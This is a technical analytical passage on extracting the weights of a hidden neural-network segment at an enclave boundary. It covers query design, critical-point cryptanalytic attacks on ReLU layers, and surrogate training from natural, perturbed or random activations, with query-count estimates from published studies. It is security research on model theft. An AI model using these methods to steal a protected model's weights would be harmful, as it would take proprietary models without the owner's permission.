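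The first pair of queries is badly conditioned, which means small errors in the answers cause large errors in the solution. Natural activations often have this problem because they vary little in some directions. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, note that machine-learning data often have a few directions with large variance and a long tail of directions with little.

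How much this matters depends on the kind of copy. Suppose each visible output is w·h plus a random error with variance σ², ignoring the bias. The owner makes n queries and fits the weights by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between predicted and observed outputs. Let S be the average of hhᵀ over natural activations. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d are the average squared sizes of natural activations along d perpendicular directions, and their sum, trace S, is the average squared length, or energy. Let M be the same average over the activations that the owner queries.

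For Gaussian queries, Tripuraneni and colleagues give the exact expected squared error of the copy on natural activations:

error = σ² · trace(S M⁻¹) / (n − d − 1).

They use the formula to study how well a fitted model performs when the test data change. Here the test data are the natural activations, and the owner chooses the queries. If the queries are natural too, M equals S and the error becomes σ²d / (n − d − 1), or about σ²d/n when n is large. The error no longer depends on the eigenvalues because two effects cancel: the owner estimates the weights badly along weak directions, but natural activations have only small components along those directions. A steep spectrum therefore does not make natural queries any worse at producing a copy that works on natural data.

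Real activations are not Gaussian, but Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that the d/n rate holds much more widely. He also proves that for random inputs of any distribution, no estimator can guarantee an expected error below σ²d / (n − d + 1). With d = 512, this bound is 512σ² after 512 queries, and it takes at least 1,023 randomly chosen natural queries to guarantee an expected error of σ².

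An owner who crafts impulses can reach an error of σ² with 512 queries, one for each entry. This holds for any spectrum, provided that the impulses have the same average energy as natural activations and the owner sizes each one to suit its entry. Crafting halves the number of queries needed for this accuracy because it avoids the near-coincidences that occur among random activations. The advantage shrinks as the target error falls. For an error of σ²/10, impulses need at most 5,120 queries and random natural activations need at least 5,631.

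### The best crafted design for on-distribution fidelity

Impulses are not the best choice when the natural spectrum is uneven. Statisticians study this kind of problem as optimal experimental design, which asks which measurements to take so that a fixed number of them gives the smallest error. *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* (2025) sets out the standard criteria for linear regression, and several of them match the kinds of copy that an owner might want:

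- V-optimal designs minimise the average squared prediction error over a set of points. If the points are natural activations, this is on-distribution fidelity.
- G-optimal designs minimise the largest expected squared error over the set, which is close to functional equivalence.
- A-optimal designs minimise the total squared error of the weights, and E-optimal designs minimise the error in the worst direction. Both suit parameter recovery.

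A-optimality and E-optimality belong to a family of criteria that the statistician Jack Kiefer introduced. *On Linear Regression Designs Which Maximize Information* gives a general theory of this family.

To find the best design for on-distribution fidelity, suppose the owner probes along the same perpendicular directions as S, with average energy μᵢ in direction i. With fixed probes, the error is σ²/n times the sum of λᵢ/μᵢ. Without some limit on energy the owner could reduce the error for ever by making the probes larger, so a fair comparison gives crafted and natural queries the same average energy: Σμᵢ = Σλᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

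(Σ√λᵢ)² ≤ (Σ λᵢ/μᵢ)(Σ μᵢ),

with equality when μᵢ is proportional to √λᵢ. A direction with 100 times the natural energy of another should therefore get only 10 times the probe energy. For large n, the errors are

natural: σ²d / n

crafted: σ² (trace S^½)² / (n · trace S)

Both fall in proportion to 1/n, so their ratio is also the factor by which crafting reduces the number of queries:

saving = d · trace S / (trace S^½)².

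The saving is a factor of 1 if all the eigenvalues are equal, and it can never exceed d. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² and d = 512, trace S is about 1.643 and trace S^½ is about 6.817, so the saving is 512 × 1.643 / 6.817², or about 18. In the earlier example with an effective dimension of 20, crafting would save only a factor of 1.7.

These savings were calculated for idealised spectra, not measured on a real segment. The calculations also compare the best crafted design with natural activations chosen at random, but an owner can run the prefix on thousands of photographs and query only the subset of activations that gives the smallest error. *Extensions of the regret-minimization algorithm for optimal design* studies this selection problem. A well-chosen subset would reduce the 18-fold saving, though natural activations may not include any with much energy in the weak directions.

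### Larger savings for recovering the weights

Crafting can help more when the owner wants accurate weights, because errors along weak directions then count as much as any others. With natural queries, the squared error of the weights along direction i is about σ²/(nλᵢ). The best crafted design under the same energy limit gives every direction the same energy, trace S / d, which minimises both the total error and the error in the worst direction.

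The savings in queries for d = 512 are as follows.

| How natural energy falls across 512 directions | On-distribution fidelity | Total weight error | Error in the weakest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As 1/i | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| As 1/i² | 18 | 281 | 841 |
| 99 percent in one direction, the rest shared equally | 48 | 100 | 100 |

In the third row, crafting reduces the queries needed for a good copy on natural data by a factor of 18, but those needed for the weakest direction by a factor of 841. The last row may be relevant to language models, because in the Gemma 3 experiment described earlier, the activations at a given position nearly all pointed the same way, so most of their energy lay in one direction.

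The full savings in the first column aren't achievable if rounding error is already small. An owner whose copy is accurate enough after 600 natural queries can't cut that number 18-fold, because any exact or nearly exact solution still needs about 513 queries. The full saving applies only when the owner needs many more than d queries to average out the errors.

### Nonnegative probes and large probes

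A ReLU at the start of the segment may rule out the best design for on-distribution fidelity. Suppose a layer has three inputs with equal energy. The first and second are often active together, as are the second and third, but the first and third never are. If S has 1 on its diagonal, 0.5 for the two pairs that are active together and 0 for the third pair, then S^½ has an entry of about −0.04 for the third pair. The best design therefore needs probes whose first and third entries have a negative product on average, which is impossible when the ReLU makes every entry nonnegative.

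The owner can still use impulses. If Sᵢᵢ is the average squared size of entry i, the best set of impulses has a saving of

d · ΣSᵢᵢ / (Σ√Sᵢᵢ)²,

which is never below 1. It is large when some entries are much more active than others. If all entries are equally active, it is exactly 1, even when correlations between them make the spectrum steep. Parameter recovery fares better. Impulses of equal size put equal energy in every direction, so the owner can reach the savings in the last two columns of the table without any negative entries.

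An energy limit is a proxy for the real limits on an owner, and the number format may impose a different one. Some models store activations as 8-bit integers, which have a largest value a and a rounding error of fixed size. Impulses are then inefficient because they leave all but one entry at zero. Setting a random half of the 512 entries to a in each query would give the same accuracy on the weights with about 128 times fewer queries, and setting every entry randomly to a or −a would reduce the number by another factor of about 4. Both estimates require the sums to stay within the output's range.

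In floating-point formats, rounding error grows with the size of the number, so making a probe larger eventually stops helping. An impulse of 1 on a weight of 0.3 gives an output near 0.3, which 16-bit rounding can change by up to about 0.00012. An impulse of 64 gives an output near 19.2, which rounding can change by up to 0.0078. Dividing by 64 to recover the weight brings the error back to 0.00012. Larger impulses help when the bias is much larger than the weight, but only until the weight's contribution dominates the output.

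If the bias is zero, impulses can avoid rounding error. An impulse of 1 makes the layer return the weight itself, which needs no rounding if the enclave stores weights and outputs in the same 16-bit format. Convolutions often have no bias when the next step is batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each channel. If that step runs outside the enclave, the four impulse queries would reveal every weight of the 64-channel convolution exactly. With natural activations, the layer adds up hundreds of products before the enclave rounds the total, so the owner would have to solve for the weights from inexact sums.

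## Copying a segment with hidden ReLU layers: finding each neuron's threshold

Counting equations works for a linear layer because every query involves the same unknowns in the same way. In a segment with a hidden ReLU layer, a neuron affects the output only when it is on, so two queries may involve different weights. The owner does not know in advance which neurons will be on for which query. The published attacks find points where a single neuron switches on or off, then compare the network's behaviour on the two sides.

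### Reading one neuron at its critical point

A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the output is an affine function of the input, so its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input entry) is constant. When a neuron switches, the gradient jumps. A critical point is an input at which one neuron's pre-activation (its weighted sum plus bias, before the ReLU) is zero.

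For example, take a segment with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

g(h) = 3 ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1) − ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ + 2).

At h = (1, 1), the pre-activation of the first neuron is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so this is a critical point. The other neuron has a pre-activation of 2 and stays on nearby. On the side where both neurons are on, the gradient is 3(1, −2) − (−1, 1) = (4, −7). On the other side it is (1, −1). Subtracting the second gradient from the first cancels the contribution of the neuron that stayed on and leaves (3, −6). This has the same direction as (1, −2), the weight vector of the neuron that switched.

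This direction is the neuron's signature, meaning its weight vector up to a scale factor and a sign. The scale does not matter, because the copy's outgoing weight can compensate for it. At the critical point, (1, −2)·(1, 1) + b must be zero, so the bias b is 1.

The owner cannot read gradients directly, but can estimate them by changing one input at a time by a small step and dividing the change in the output by the step size. With d inputs, this takes d + 1 queries per gradient, however many outputs the segment has.

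To find a critical point, the owner can search along a line. Suppose h₂ stays at 1 and h₁ runs from 0 to 2. At h₁ = 0 the output is −3 with slope 1, and at h₁ = 2 it is 2 with slope 4, so at least one neuron has switched in between. The lines h₁ − 3 and 4h₁ − 6 meet at h₁ = 1, where both equal −2. The owner queries (1, 1) and gets −2, which suggests that only one neuron switched. If the output had been different, the owner would have split the interval and searched again. Carlini and colleagues introduced this shortcut to replace a plain binary search, which needs about one query for every bit of precision. They say that several switches could pass the check by coincidence, but that this does not happen in practice.

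### Which side is on

The gradient jump does not show on which side of the threshold the neuron is active. ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + 1) and ReLU(−h₁ + 2h₂ − 1) switch at the same points and cause the same jump. Carlini and colleagues determine the sign by changing one hidden neuron's value while holding the others fixed.

In the example, the undecided neuron's pre-activation is 0 at (1, 1), 1 at (0, 0) and −1 at (2, 2), while the other neuron's stays at 2. The output is −2 at (1, 1), 1 at (0, 0) and −2 at (2, 2). The output changes only in the step from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the undecided neuron is on at (0, 0) and its weights are (1, −2), up to a positive scale. Steps like these exist for every neuron if the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires the layer to be no wider than its input.

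An owner who only wants a functionally equivalent copy of a segment with one hidden layer can skip this test. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), a copy with some wrong signs differs from the original by an affine function. The owner can find that function with d + 1 queries and add it to the copy. Signs matter for parameter recovery and when another hidden layer follows. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that one wrong sign typically ruins the recovery of the next layer.

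Once the owner knows every neuron in the first hidden layer, they can compute that layer's outputs for any h. If only a linear layer remains, they can solve for it from answers they already have. Otherwise they treat the recovered layer's outputs as the input to the next hidden layer and start again.

### What the 2020 attack assumed and cost

Earlier attacks used gradient jumps to copy networks with one hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues extended the method to several layers in 2020, and later attacks build on theirs. These multi-layer attacks assume that the attacker can send any input, sees the raw output, and knows the architecture. They also assume that the target computes in 64-bit arithmetic. An owner at an unprotected enclave boundary can usually meet the first three conditions, but many deployed models use fewer than 64 bits.

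The table lists four of their results. A 784-32-1 network has 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2, about 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5, about 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5, about 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8, about 228,000 | 206 |

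Copying the networks with two and three hidden layers took several times as many queries per parameter as copying those with one. The deeper networks are also much smaller, so part of the difference may come from queries that are needed regardless of size.

Computation can be a tighter limit than the number of queries. When a layer is wider than its input, the sign test above fails, and Carlini and colleagues instead try every combination of signs. This needs few extra queries, but a layer with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² combinations to try.

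### Why deeper layers are harder

About half the neurons in a layer output zero at any given point, which hides the weights that the next layer attaches to them. In the second hidden layer, the attacker therefore gets a partial signature, such as (2, 4, ?, 6), and has to find another critical point of the same neuron where a different set of inputs is on. If that point gives (1, 2, 5, ?), the first two entries have the same ratio in both vectors, so the attacker can halve the first vector and merge the two into (1, 2, 5, 3).

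For years this worked only close to the input. In a EUROCRYPT 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues say that earlier attacks could barely get past the third hidden layer. They cite an attempt by Foerster and colleagues that had not recovered the fourth of a network's eight hidden layers after 36 hours. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to two problems that grow with depth.

One problem is rank deficiency. Suppose six neurons are on in the second hidden layer but only four in the first. Any small change at the input has to pass through those four neurons, so the six outputs can move in at most four independent directions. The attacker then has at most four independent equations for six weights, and the original attack returned a wrong signature in such cases. In a trained network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, only about 6 percent of the critical points in the fourth layer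 gave a system with a unique solution, compared with about 44 percent if every neuron were on or off independently with even odds.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by keeping the whole set of possible solutions from each critical point. The true weights must lie in every set that comes from the same neuron, so intersecting those sets narrows down the weights. This made at least 90 percent of the layer's critical points usable.

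The other problem is that neurons in deeper layers also cause gradient jumps, and an attacker can't tell from a jump which layer the switching neuron is in. Liu and colleagues show that critical points from deeper layers can give consistent signatures if the same neurons are on in the layers between. Carlini and colleagues had expected those signatures to be inconsistent, so they attributed any recurring direction to the layer under attack.

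To filter out thresholds from deeper layers, the attacker follows each threshold across the input space. A threshold in the layer under attack bends only where a neuron in an earlier layer switches, and the attacker already knows those neurons. A bend anywhere else means that the threshold belongs to a deeper layer. Fewer of these unwanted thresholds turn up in wide networks. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the attack on layer four found 189 candidate neurons, and only three came from deeper layers.

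They also avoid the exhaustive search for signs. In a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, an earlier method by Canales-Martínez and colleagues got 15 signs wrong, while the new method got none wrong. Both methods started each layer with the correct weights for all earlier layers, so the comparison tested only sign recovery.

With these changes, Liu and colleagues used only queries to extract all eight hidden layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They recovered almost all the weights, and the relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73 percent of the input space. This is a large gain in depth, but the networks had only eight neurons per hidden layer, far fewer than a typical layer in a deployed model.

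### What changes when the owner writes the segment's input

An owner who writes h and reads g(h) avoids most of these problems in the segment's first hidden layer. They can change each input entry separately, so one pair of gradients gives a complete signature. Rank deficiency cannot occur, because no hidden layer comes between the written tensor and the weights. The owner also has no earlier layers to recover, so no errors carry over from them. If the segment has only one hidden layer, every critical point belongs to it. The exposed suffix adds no critical points, because the owner reads g(h) before the suffix runs.

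An owner who can only run images through the prefix has a harder time. If the prefix ends in a ReLU, many entries of h are zero at any given critical point and stay zero under small changes to the image, so the owner can't measure their weights there. If half of 512 entries are zero each time, independently, the owner would need about ten critical points per neuron to see every weight. This need not add many gradient measurements, because the owner only has to measure the missing weights each time. But the owner has to find an image for each critical point, and some of those images may not exist. In the earlier example of the bent line, no reachable activation revealed the neuron's second weight.

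Natural activations are nearly useless for this method. To calculate a gradient, the owner needs at least d + 1 activations that all turn on the same hidden neurons, and two photographs will rarely turn on exactly the same neurons out of several hundred. The method depends on crafted or carefully searched activations, so it makes little sense to count the natural queries they save here.

If the segment has a second hidden layer, the attack can again recover only partial signatures, and it can again be unclear which layer a critical point belongs to. Rank deficiency can recur starting at the third hidden layer, because it requires an earlier hidden layer with fewer active neurons than the layer feeding the one under attack.

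Crafting can still help with the second hidden layer. If the first hidden layer is no wider than its input and its weight vectors are independent, the owner can solve for an h that produces any chosen set of positive outputs from it. In the two-neuron example, the outputs 5 and 3 require

h₁ − 2h₂ + 1 = 5 and −h₁ + h₂ + 2 = 3,

and the only solution is h = (−6, −5). By choosing activations like this, the owner can keep all the neurons in the first hidden layer on and get complete signatures in the second. Here both entries are negative, so a prefix that ends in a ReLU could never produce this activation. The trick also fails if the enclave applies a ReLU to h before anything else.

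The owner has even less control over the inputs to the third hidden layer. To set them, the owner would need particular outputs from the first hidden layer, and some of those might have to be negative, which a ReLU cannot produce.

### Using every output at once

Carlini and colleagues worked with a single output number, but an owner at the boundary may see hundreds. Abad and colleagues show that the extra outputs have a simple structure. With m outputs and d inputs, the gradient becomes an m × d matrix called the Jacobian. When one neuron switches, the Jacobian changes by

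J₁ − J₂ = c wᵀ,

where w contains the neuron's incoming weights and c contains its effect on each output. If the neuron is not in the first hidden layer, the incoming weights take the layers before it into account. This is a rank-one matrix, which means that all its rows are multiples of one vector and all its columns are multiples of another.

Suppose the segment in the example had a second output, to which the neuron at its critical point had outgoing weight −2. The jump would then have the rows (3, −6) and (−2, 4). Both rows are multiples of (1, −2), the direction of the neuron's incoming weights, and both columns are multiples of (3, −2), its outgoing weights. In a segment with one hidden layer, the owner can therefore recover a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights from a single critical point, but still has to determine the sign of the incoming weights.

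In exact arithmetic, one row is enough to find the signature. With rounding, the rows give slightly different signatures, so Abad and colleagues use a singular value decomposition to find the rank-one matrix closest to the measured one.

They tested the method on networks with 784 inputs and either 8 or 32 hidden neurons, starting from an estimated critical point. The table gives their results for networks trained on handwritten digits. Each entry is a median. The error is the largest mistake in any weight or the bias, after scaling the weight vector to length one.

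| Arithmetic | Usable crossings | Error from one output | Error from all outputs | All outputs, longest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.0041 | 0.00082 | 0.049 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The single-output method, modelled on the 2020 attack, took about 6,000 queries per neuron. The all-outputs method took 1,570, for two gradients of 785 queries each. The last column is for a version that makes each step as long as possible without crossing another threshold, which reduces the effect of rounding errors. It took between 17,000 and 55,000 queries per neuron.

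At 32 bits, using all the outputs reduced the error by a factor of five with about a quarter of the queries. Longer steps made the results much more accurate at 64 bits but less accurate at 32, because rounding hid the thresholds that the steps were supposed to avoid. In the trained networks, 44 percent of the steps that passed the check had crossed a threshold.

At 16 bits the method mostly failed. In the trained networks, only about one attempted crossing in 90 was usable, and the typical recovered weight vector was about 50 degrees from the true one, whether the attacker used one output or all of them. The method did better on networks with random weights, where using all outputs reduced the error to about 18 degrees and a further refinement reduced it to about 7.

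This is a serious obstacle for an owner whose enclave computes in 16 bits. It would probably be worse in a real segment, because a layer with 512 neurons has far more thresholds than one with 32, leaving less room between them for steps large enough to survive rounding. A better estimator might still extract more information from the same outputs.

### Extra access and other activation functions

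In *Extraction meets Distillation*, an October working draft, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) give the attacker more access than the owner of a partitioned model has. They aim to copy networks that return only labels, but they disclose that their implementation also reads hidden activations, exact gradients and the true weights of earlier layers. The owner has the true weights of the prefix and can estimate gradients from g(h), but cannot read activations inside the segment or check a candidate neuron against its true weights. These results are therefore an optimistic guide to what the owner could do.

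Even with this help, the deeper layers of ReLU networks were hard to recover. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, the attack recovered the directions of 64, 61, 14 and 0 neurons, from the first layer to the last. With Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor (here 0.01) instead of replacing them with zero, it recovered 63, 60, 49 and 54.

A Leaky ReLU neuron always passes on some of any change in its input, so applying Leaky ReLU cannot reduce the rank of the equations, while applying ReLU can, as Biswas and colleagues prove. They also note that repeatedly multiplying by a small factor can make the equations more sensitive to error. The comparison of the two attacks favours Leaky ReLU, though, because the Leaky ReLU attack accepted candidates by comparing them with the true weights, while the ReLU attack used a stricter numerical test.

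The same experiments show that agreement on labels is weak evidence that the parameters match. For a ReLU network with 56 hidden neurons, the attack recovered only 29 directions, and its average sign accuracy across layers was 35 percent. Yet after further training on the target's labels, the copy agreed with the target on every evaluation input. The task, separating clusters of synthetic points, was easy, and the target itself did it perfectly.

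Many transformers use GELU or SiLU, which are smooth curves without a sharp bend. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their attack would not work on any activation function that is not piecewise linear. Researchers have since extended cryptanalytic extraction to GELU and SiLU in work presented at CRYPTO 2026.

Curvature can take the place of the gradient jump. For one output and one hidden layer with activation function φ, the matrix of second derivatives is

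Σⱼ cⱼ φ″(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where zⱼ is neuron j's pre-activation, wⱼ its incoming weights and cⱼ its outgoing weight. For GELU, φ″ is about 0.8 at z = 0 and shrinks to about 0.002 in size at z = ±4. Each neuron therefore bends the output in a band around its threshold. Where the owner finds only one neuron within its band, the second derivatives give that neuron's direction. In a wide layer, many neurons will be in their bands at once, and the owner has to separate their contributions. Rounding is also a bigger problem, because estimating a second derivative means dividing the rounding error by the square of the step size. An attack on a smooth segment should therefore need higher precision than one on a ReLU segment of the same shape.

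### Two estimates for a segment with 512 hidden neurons

Suppose a segment has 512 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and 512 outputs. It has 525,312 weights and biases. The freedom to rescale each hidden neuron removes 512 of these, leaving 524,800 unknowns. Each query returns 512 numbers, so 1,025 queries give as many equations as unknowns.

This count is the same for natural and crafted activations, as long as the natural ones span the space and switch every neuron on and off. But the equations are nonlinear, so even with 1,025 queries, the solution may not be unique or practical to find.

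The other estimate uses the method in this section. Measuring two full gradients for each neuron takes 2 × 513 × 512 = 525,312 queries, about 512 times as many as the previous estimate. This excludes the search for critical points and any queries for the signs. The same formula gives about 50,000 queries for the 784-32-1 network and 201,000 for the 784-128-1 network. Carlini and colleagues used 12 and 15 times as many, respectively, with only one output to read.

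Both figures are rough estimates, not proven bounds on what an attack would need in practice. The larger one is probably well above the minimum for this shape. Each pair of gradients differs by c wᵀ, which depends on about 1,000 numbers, but the owner measures 262,144 entries on each side to find it.

The column structure found by Abad and colleagues suggests a way to use fewer queries. When the owner crosses a neuron's threshold along a single line, the slopes of all 512 outputs jump in proportion to c, so a few queries reveal the neuron's outgoing weights up to scale. If the owner did this for every neuron and the matrix of outgoing weights were invertible, they could undo the last layer and recover each hidden neuron's output, up to scale, from every later answer. Finding the incoming weights would then be close to the linear problem, in which all the neurons share the same queries. Abad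 and colleagues do not attempt this, and they warn that columns alone leave biases and signs ambiguous. The method would also need precise arithmetic, because inverting a 512 × 512 matrix can greatly amplify small errors in the columns.

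## Training a surrogate on natural, perturbed and random activations

An owner who can't locate thresholds in 16-bit arithmetic can collect pairs (h, g(h)) and train a surrogate ĝ for the segment on them. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the average squared error |ĝ(h) − g(h)|² over the pairs. Rounding affects this method much less because it doesn't divide tiny differences by tiny steps. However, the owner has no guarantee about activations unlike those in the pairs, so the choice of queries matters.

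Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe this attack in *TBNet*, writing that an attacker who watches the tensors entering and leaving the enclave can train substitute layers with similar functionality. They use this risk to argue for a design in which data flows only into the enclave, but they give no query count. In the *TEESlice* experiments, Li and colleagues instead train a copy of the whole model on the labels the original returns, using between 50 and 30,000 queries in one comparison.

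### What a full output tensor adds

The owner could train the surrogate on labels alone, by running its output through the exposed suffix and correcting the surrogate whenever the label is wrong. But very different tensors can lead to the same label. If the suffix outputs "cat" whenever the first of two numbers is larger, g(h) = (5, 1) and ĝ(h) = (2, 1.9) both give "cat", and the owner would not correct the surrogate. Comparing the tensors directly gives errors of 3 and 0.9.

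A segment that ends after VGG16's fourth pooling layer returns 100,352 numbers per query, or about 100 million over 1,000 queries. Even where these numbers carry some of the same information, the owner can use each one to measure how far off the surrogate is and in which direction.

Squared error weights every entry of g(h) equally, but the suffix's output may depend strongly on some entries and not at all on others. Since the owner can read the suffix, they can add a term to the training loss that compares s(ĝ(h)) with s(g(h)). This requires more computation but no extra queries.

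### Starting from a public model or from the exposed layers

Many developers build a private model by adapting a public one, so the owner may already have a rough version of the hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues use this in their attacks on partitioned models. Their attacker takes a public model, swaps in the layers that the victim exposes, and trains the result on queried data.

For a linear segment, we can calculate how much good starting weights help. Suppose the true weights are W, the surrogate starts at W₀, and the owner makes fewer queries than there are inputs. Gradient descent changes the weights only within the span of the queries, so the remaining error is (W − W₀)P, where P projects onto the directions orthogonal to every query. If private training moved the weights by 5 percent, spread evenly over directions, starting from the public weights leaves 1/400 of the squared error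 left by starting from zero. An exact copy still requires d + 1 queries, however close the starting weights are.

The exposed layers can be even more useful. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) studies a network divided between a client, who holds the first layers, and a server, which holds the rest. The client wants to copy the server's layers. The network, a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 91.9 percent accurate. With five layers hidden, an attacker who had the known layers and 1,000 labelled training images made a copy that was 90.8 percent accurate without querying the server. A copy made from the same images without the known layers was 49.6 percent accurate.

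An owner with labelled data could do the same with a middle segment by training ĝ in place between the fixed prefix and suffix. That study didn't include a test on a middle segment, but knowing the later layers as well should make the task easier. Showing that some kind of query is efficient therefore requires comparing it with making no queries.

### Natural activations and activations of unrelated images

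Natural activations provide the training data the surrogate needs for on-distribution fidelity, without using queries on behaviour that never occurs in use. However, they cover rare behaviour poorly. If a neuron switches on for one photograph in 1,000, the owner sees it about once per 1,000 queries made with randomly chosen photographs. Running the prefix uses no queries, so the owner can run it on many photographs and query only the unusual ones. Training on natural activations also places almost no limit on the surrogate's worst-case error.

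Attacks that copy whole models have often used unrelated images because the attacker had nothing better. The best-known example is Knockoff Nets (2019). As *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes it, the attacker sends ordinary photographs from the public ImageNet collection, records the full vector of class probabilities the target returns, and trains a public pre-trained model on them. The attacker does not know the target's training data, its architecture or even what its classes mean.

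*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the attack takes thousands of queries and is very effective. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) summarises follow-up experiments by Atli and colleagues on five complex models. The attack worked even when the copy had a different architecture, provided that both models used pre-trained architectures. The starting weights, rather than the queries, therefore probably explain part of the attack's success.

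Unrelated photographs produce reachable activations at an enclave boundary. After an early cut, these activations should resemble natural ones, since the first layers of an image network mostly respond to edges and textures. After a late cut, channels that respond to the model's own subject may stay near zero, so the surrogate would learn little about them. This is conjecture, but the results of Li, Rakin and colleagues fit it. Their server returned gradients, which measure how the model's loss changes with each entry of the boundary activation. One attack trained the surrogate to reproduce these gradients on images from another dataset. It worked better with CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has different classes, than with house numbers or handwritten digits.

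The table shows how often the copies' labels agreed with the original's. The first three attacks had 100,000 gradient queries, and the last two had none.

| What the attacker trained on | 2 hidden layers | 5 hidden layers | 8 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, matching gradients | 99.9% | 84.3% | 12.6% |
| Images optimised from noise | 98.2% | 86.3% | 36.1% |
| Images from a trained generator | 98.4% | 87.5% | 18.6% |
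| 1,000 labelled training images | 99.3% | 94.8% | 71.8% |
| The same images, without the known layers | 50.6% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

The choice of images hardly matters with two hidden layers, but real training images work much better with eight. This is the closest published experiment to the enclave case, but the attacks differ in their training methods as well as their images. The attacker also optimised images rather than activations, so every activation the server received was reachable from some image.

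Much of the collapse at eight layers probably happens because the attacker can't see the model's outputs. When Li, Rakin and colleagues let the server return predictions, CIFAR-100 queries gave very accurate copies even with many layers hidden. An attack that generates its own images succeeded with five hidden layers after two million queries.

### Mixtures and small perturbations

The owner can also average two natural activations, h and h′. If the segment is linear and the owner has already queried both, this query adds no information, because the output must be the average of g(h) and g(h′). In a ReLU segment, an output that differs from that average shows that at least one neuron switches between h and h′. Training on such averages therefore helps the surrogate learn thresholds between natural activations.

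Mixtures also have different statistics from natural activations. The average of two independent activations has half the natural variance, so extreme values are rarer. It also has fewer zeros. If each entry is independently zero half the time, only a quarter of the entries in the average are zero. The surrogate then learns how the segment handles blends of unrelated inputs, such as a cat and a truck, which may not matter in use. Mixtures probably improve on-distribution fidelity only when natural activations are scarce, and they limit the worst-case error mainly between the points the owner mixed.

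Small perturbations teach slopes. Suppose the owner adds independent noise of variance σ² to every entry of h. Write e for the difference ĝ − g and J for the matrix of its slopes at h. As long as no neuron switches, the expected squared error is

|e(h)|² + σ²‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. Training on perturbed activations therefore penalises wrong slopes as well as wrong values. It also exposes errors along a direction u in which natural activations never vary. With σ = 0.1, a weight error of 1 along u adds 0.01 to the squared error.

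Training on perturbed natural activations improves the copy near the natural data, but not on the natural activations themselves if the copy's only errors lie along u. If photographs are plentiful, a new one should usually provide more information about normal use than a slightly altered old one. Rounding also limits how small the noise can be.

Early attacks on whole models started with a few seed images and repeatedly added perturbations too small to see. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that these attacks produce much less accurate copies than other attacks do. It attributes this to their aim of locating the target's decision boundaries, usually to help construct images that fool the target. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* adds that these attacks worked only on small datasets.

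### Random tensors matched in mean and variance

Random noise can be enough to copy a simple model. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) queried image classifiers with pixels that were randomly on or off. They knew the architecture and could read the class probabilities. On real test images, their copy of a handwritten digit classifier was 96 percent accurate, and their copy of a classifier for handwritten Japanese characters was 82 percent accurate. They suggest that the gap reflects the complexity of the dataset. Handwriting also suits this method because most pixels in the images are nearly black or nearly white, like the noise.

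Krishna, Tomar and colleagues similarly used random sequences of words to copy BERT-based language models in *Thieves of Sesame Street* (2020). The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* lists the paper among attacks on commercial-style interfaces. Random words still pass through the embedding layer and the prefix, so the activations they produce at a later boundary are reachable and may be closer to natural activations than a random tensor is.

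An enclave owner can improve on plain noise by giving each entry its natural mean and variance, which can be measured with only the prefix and some photographs. But matching each entry separately ignores the correlations between entries, so it can turn a neuron on or off at the wrong times.

Suppose that natural entries are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and that 100 of them have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The neuron

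ReLU(h₁ + … + h₁₀₀ − 50)

is on for about 24 percent of natural activations. If the owner draws the entries independently, their sum varies much less, and the neuron is on about once in 3.5 million queries. The surrogate would never learn about it. Now suppose two other entries, a and b, have a correlation of 0.99. The neuron ReLU(a − b − 1) practically never switches on in normal use, but it is on for 24 percent of the independent tensors. The owner then spends queries learning a response that doesn't matter.

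Drawing tensors with the natural covariance would fix both problems in this Gaussian example, but real activations have further structure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* assembles activations from the learned components of a sparse autoencoder to capture some of this structure. Its simplest method picks components at random, a second matches how often each component is active, and a third also reproduces the angles between components. The owner of a split language model could use the same methods to make more realistic random tensors.

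### Evidence from compressing one layer at a time

Researchers who compress networks without the original data face a similar problem, although they can read the weights. *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) kept the means and covariances of a network's activations, sampled new activations from them, and searched for inputs that would reproduce the samples. A common method today, which *STARS* (2026) sets out, starts from random images and adjusts them until they match the mean and variance stored at each batch-normalisation layer:

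loss = Σ over layers of ( |mean − stored mean|² + |variance − stored variance|² ).

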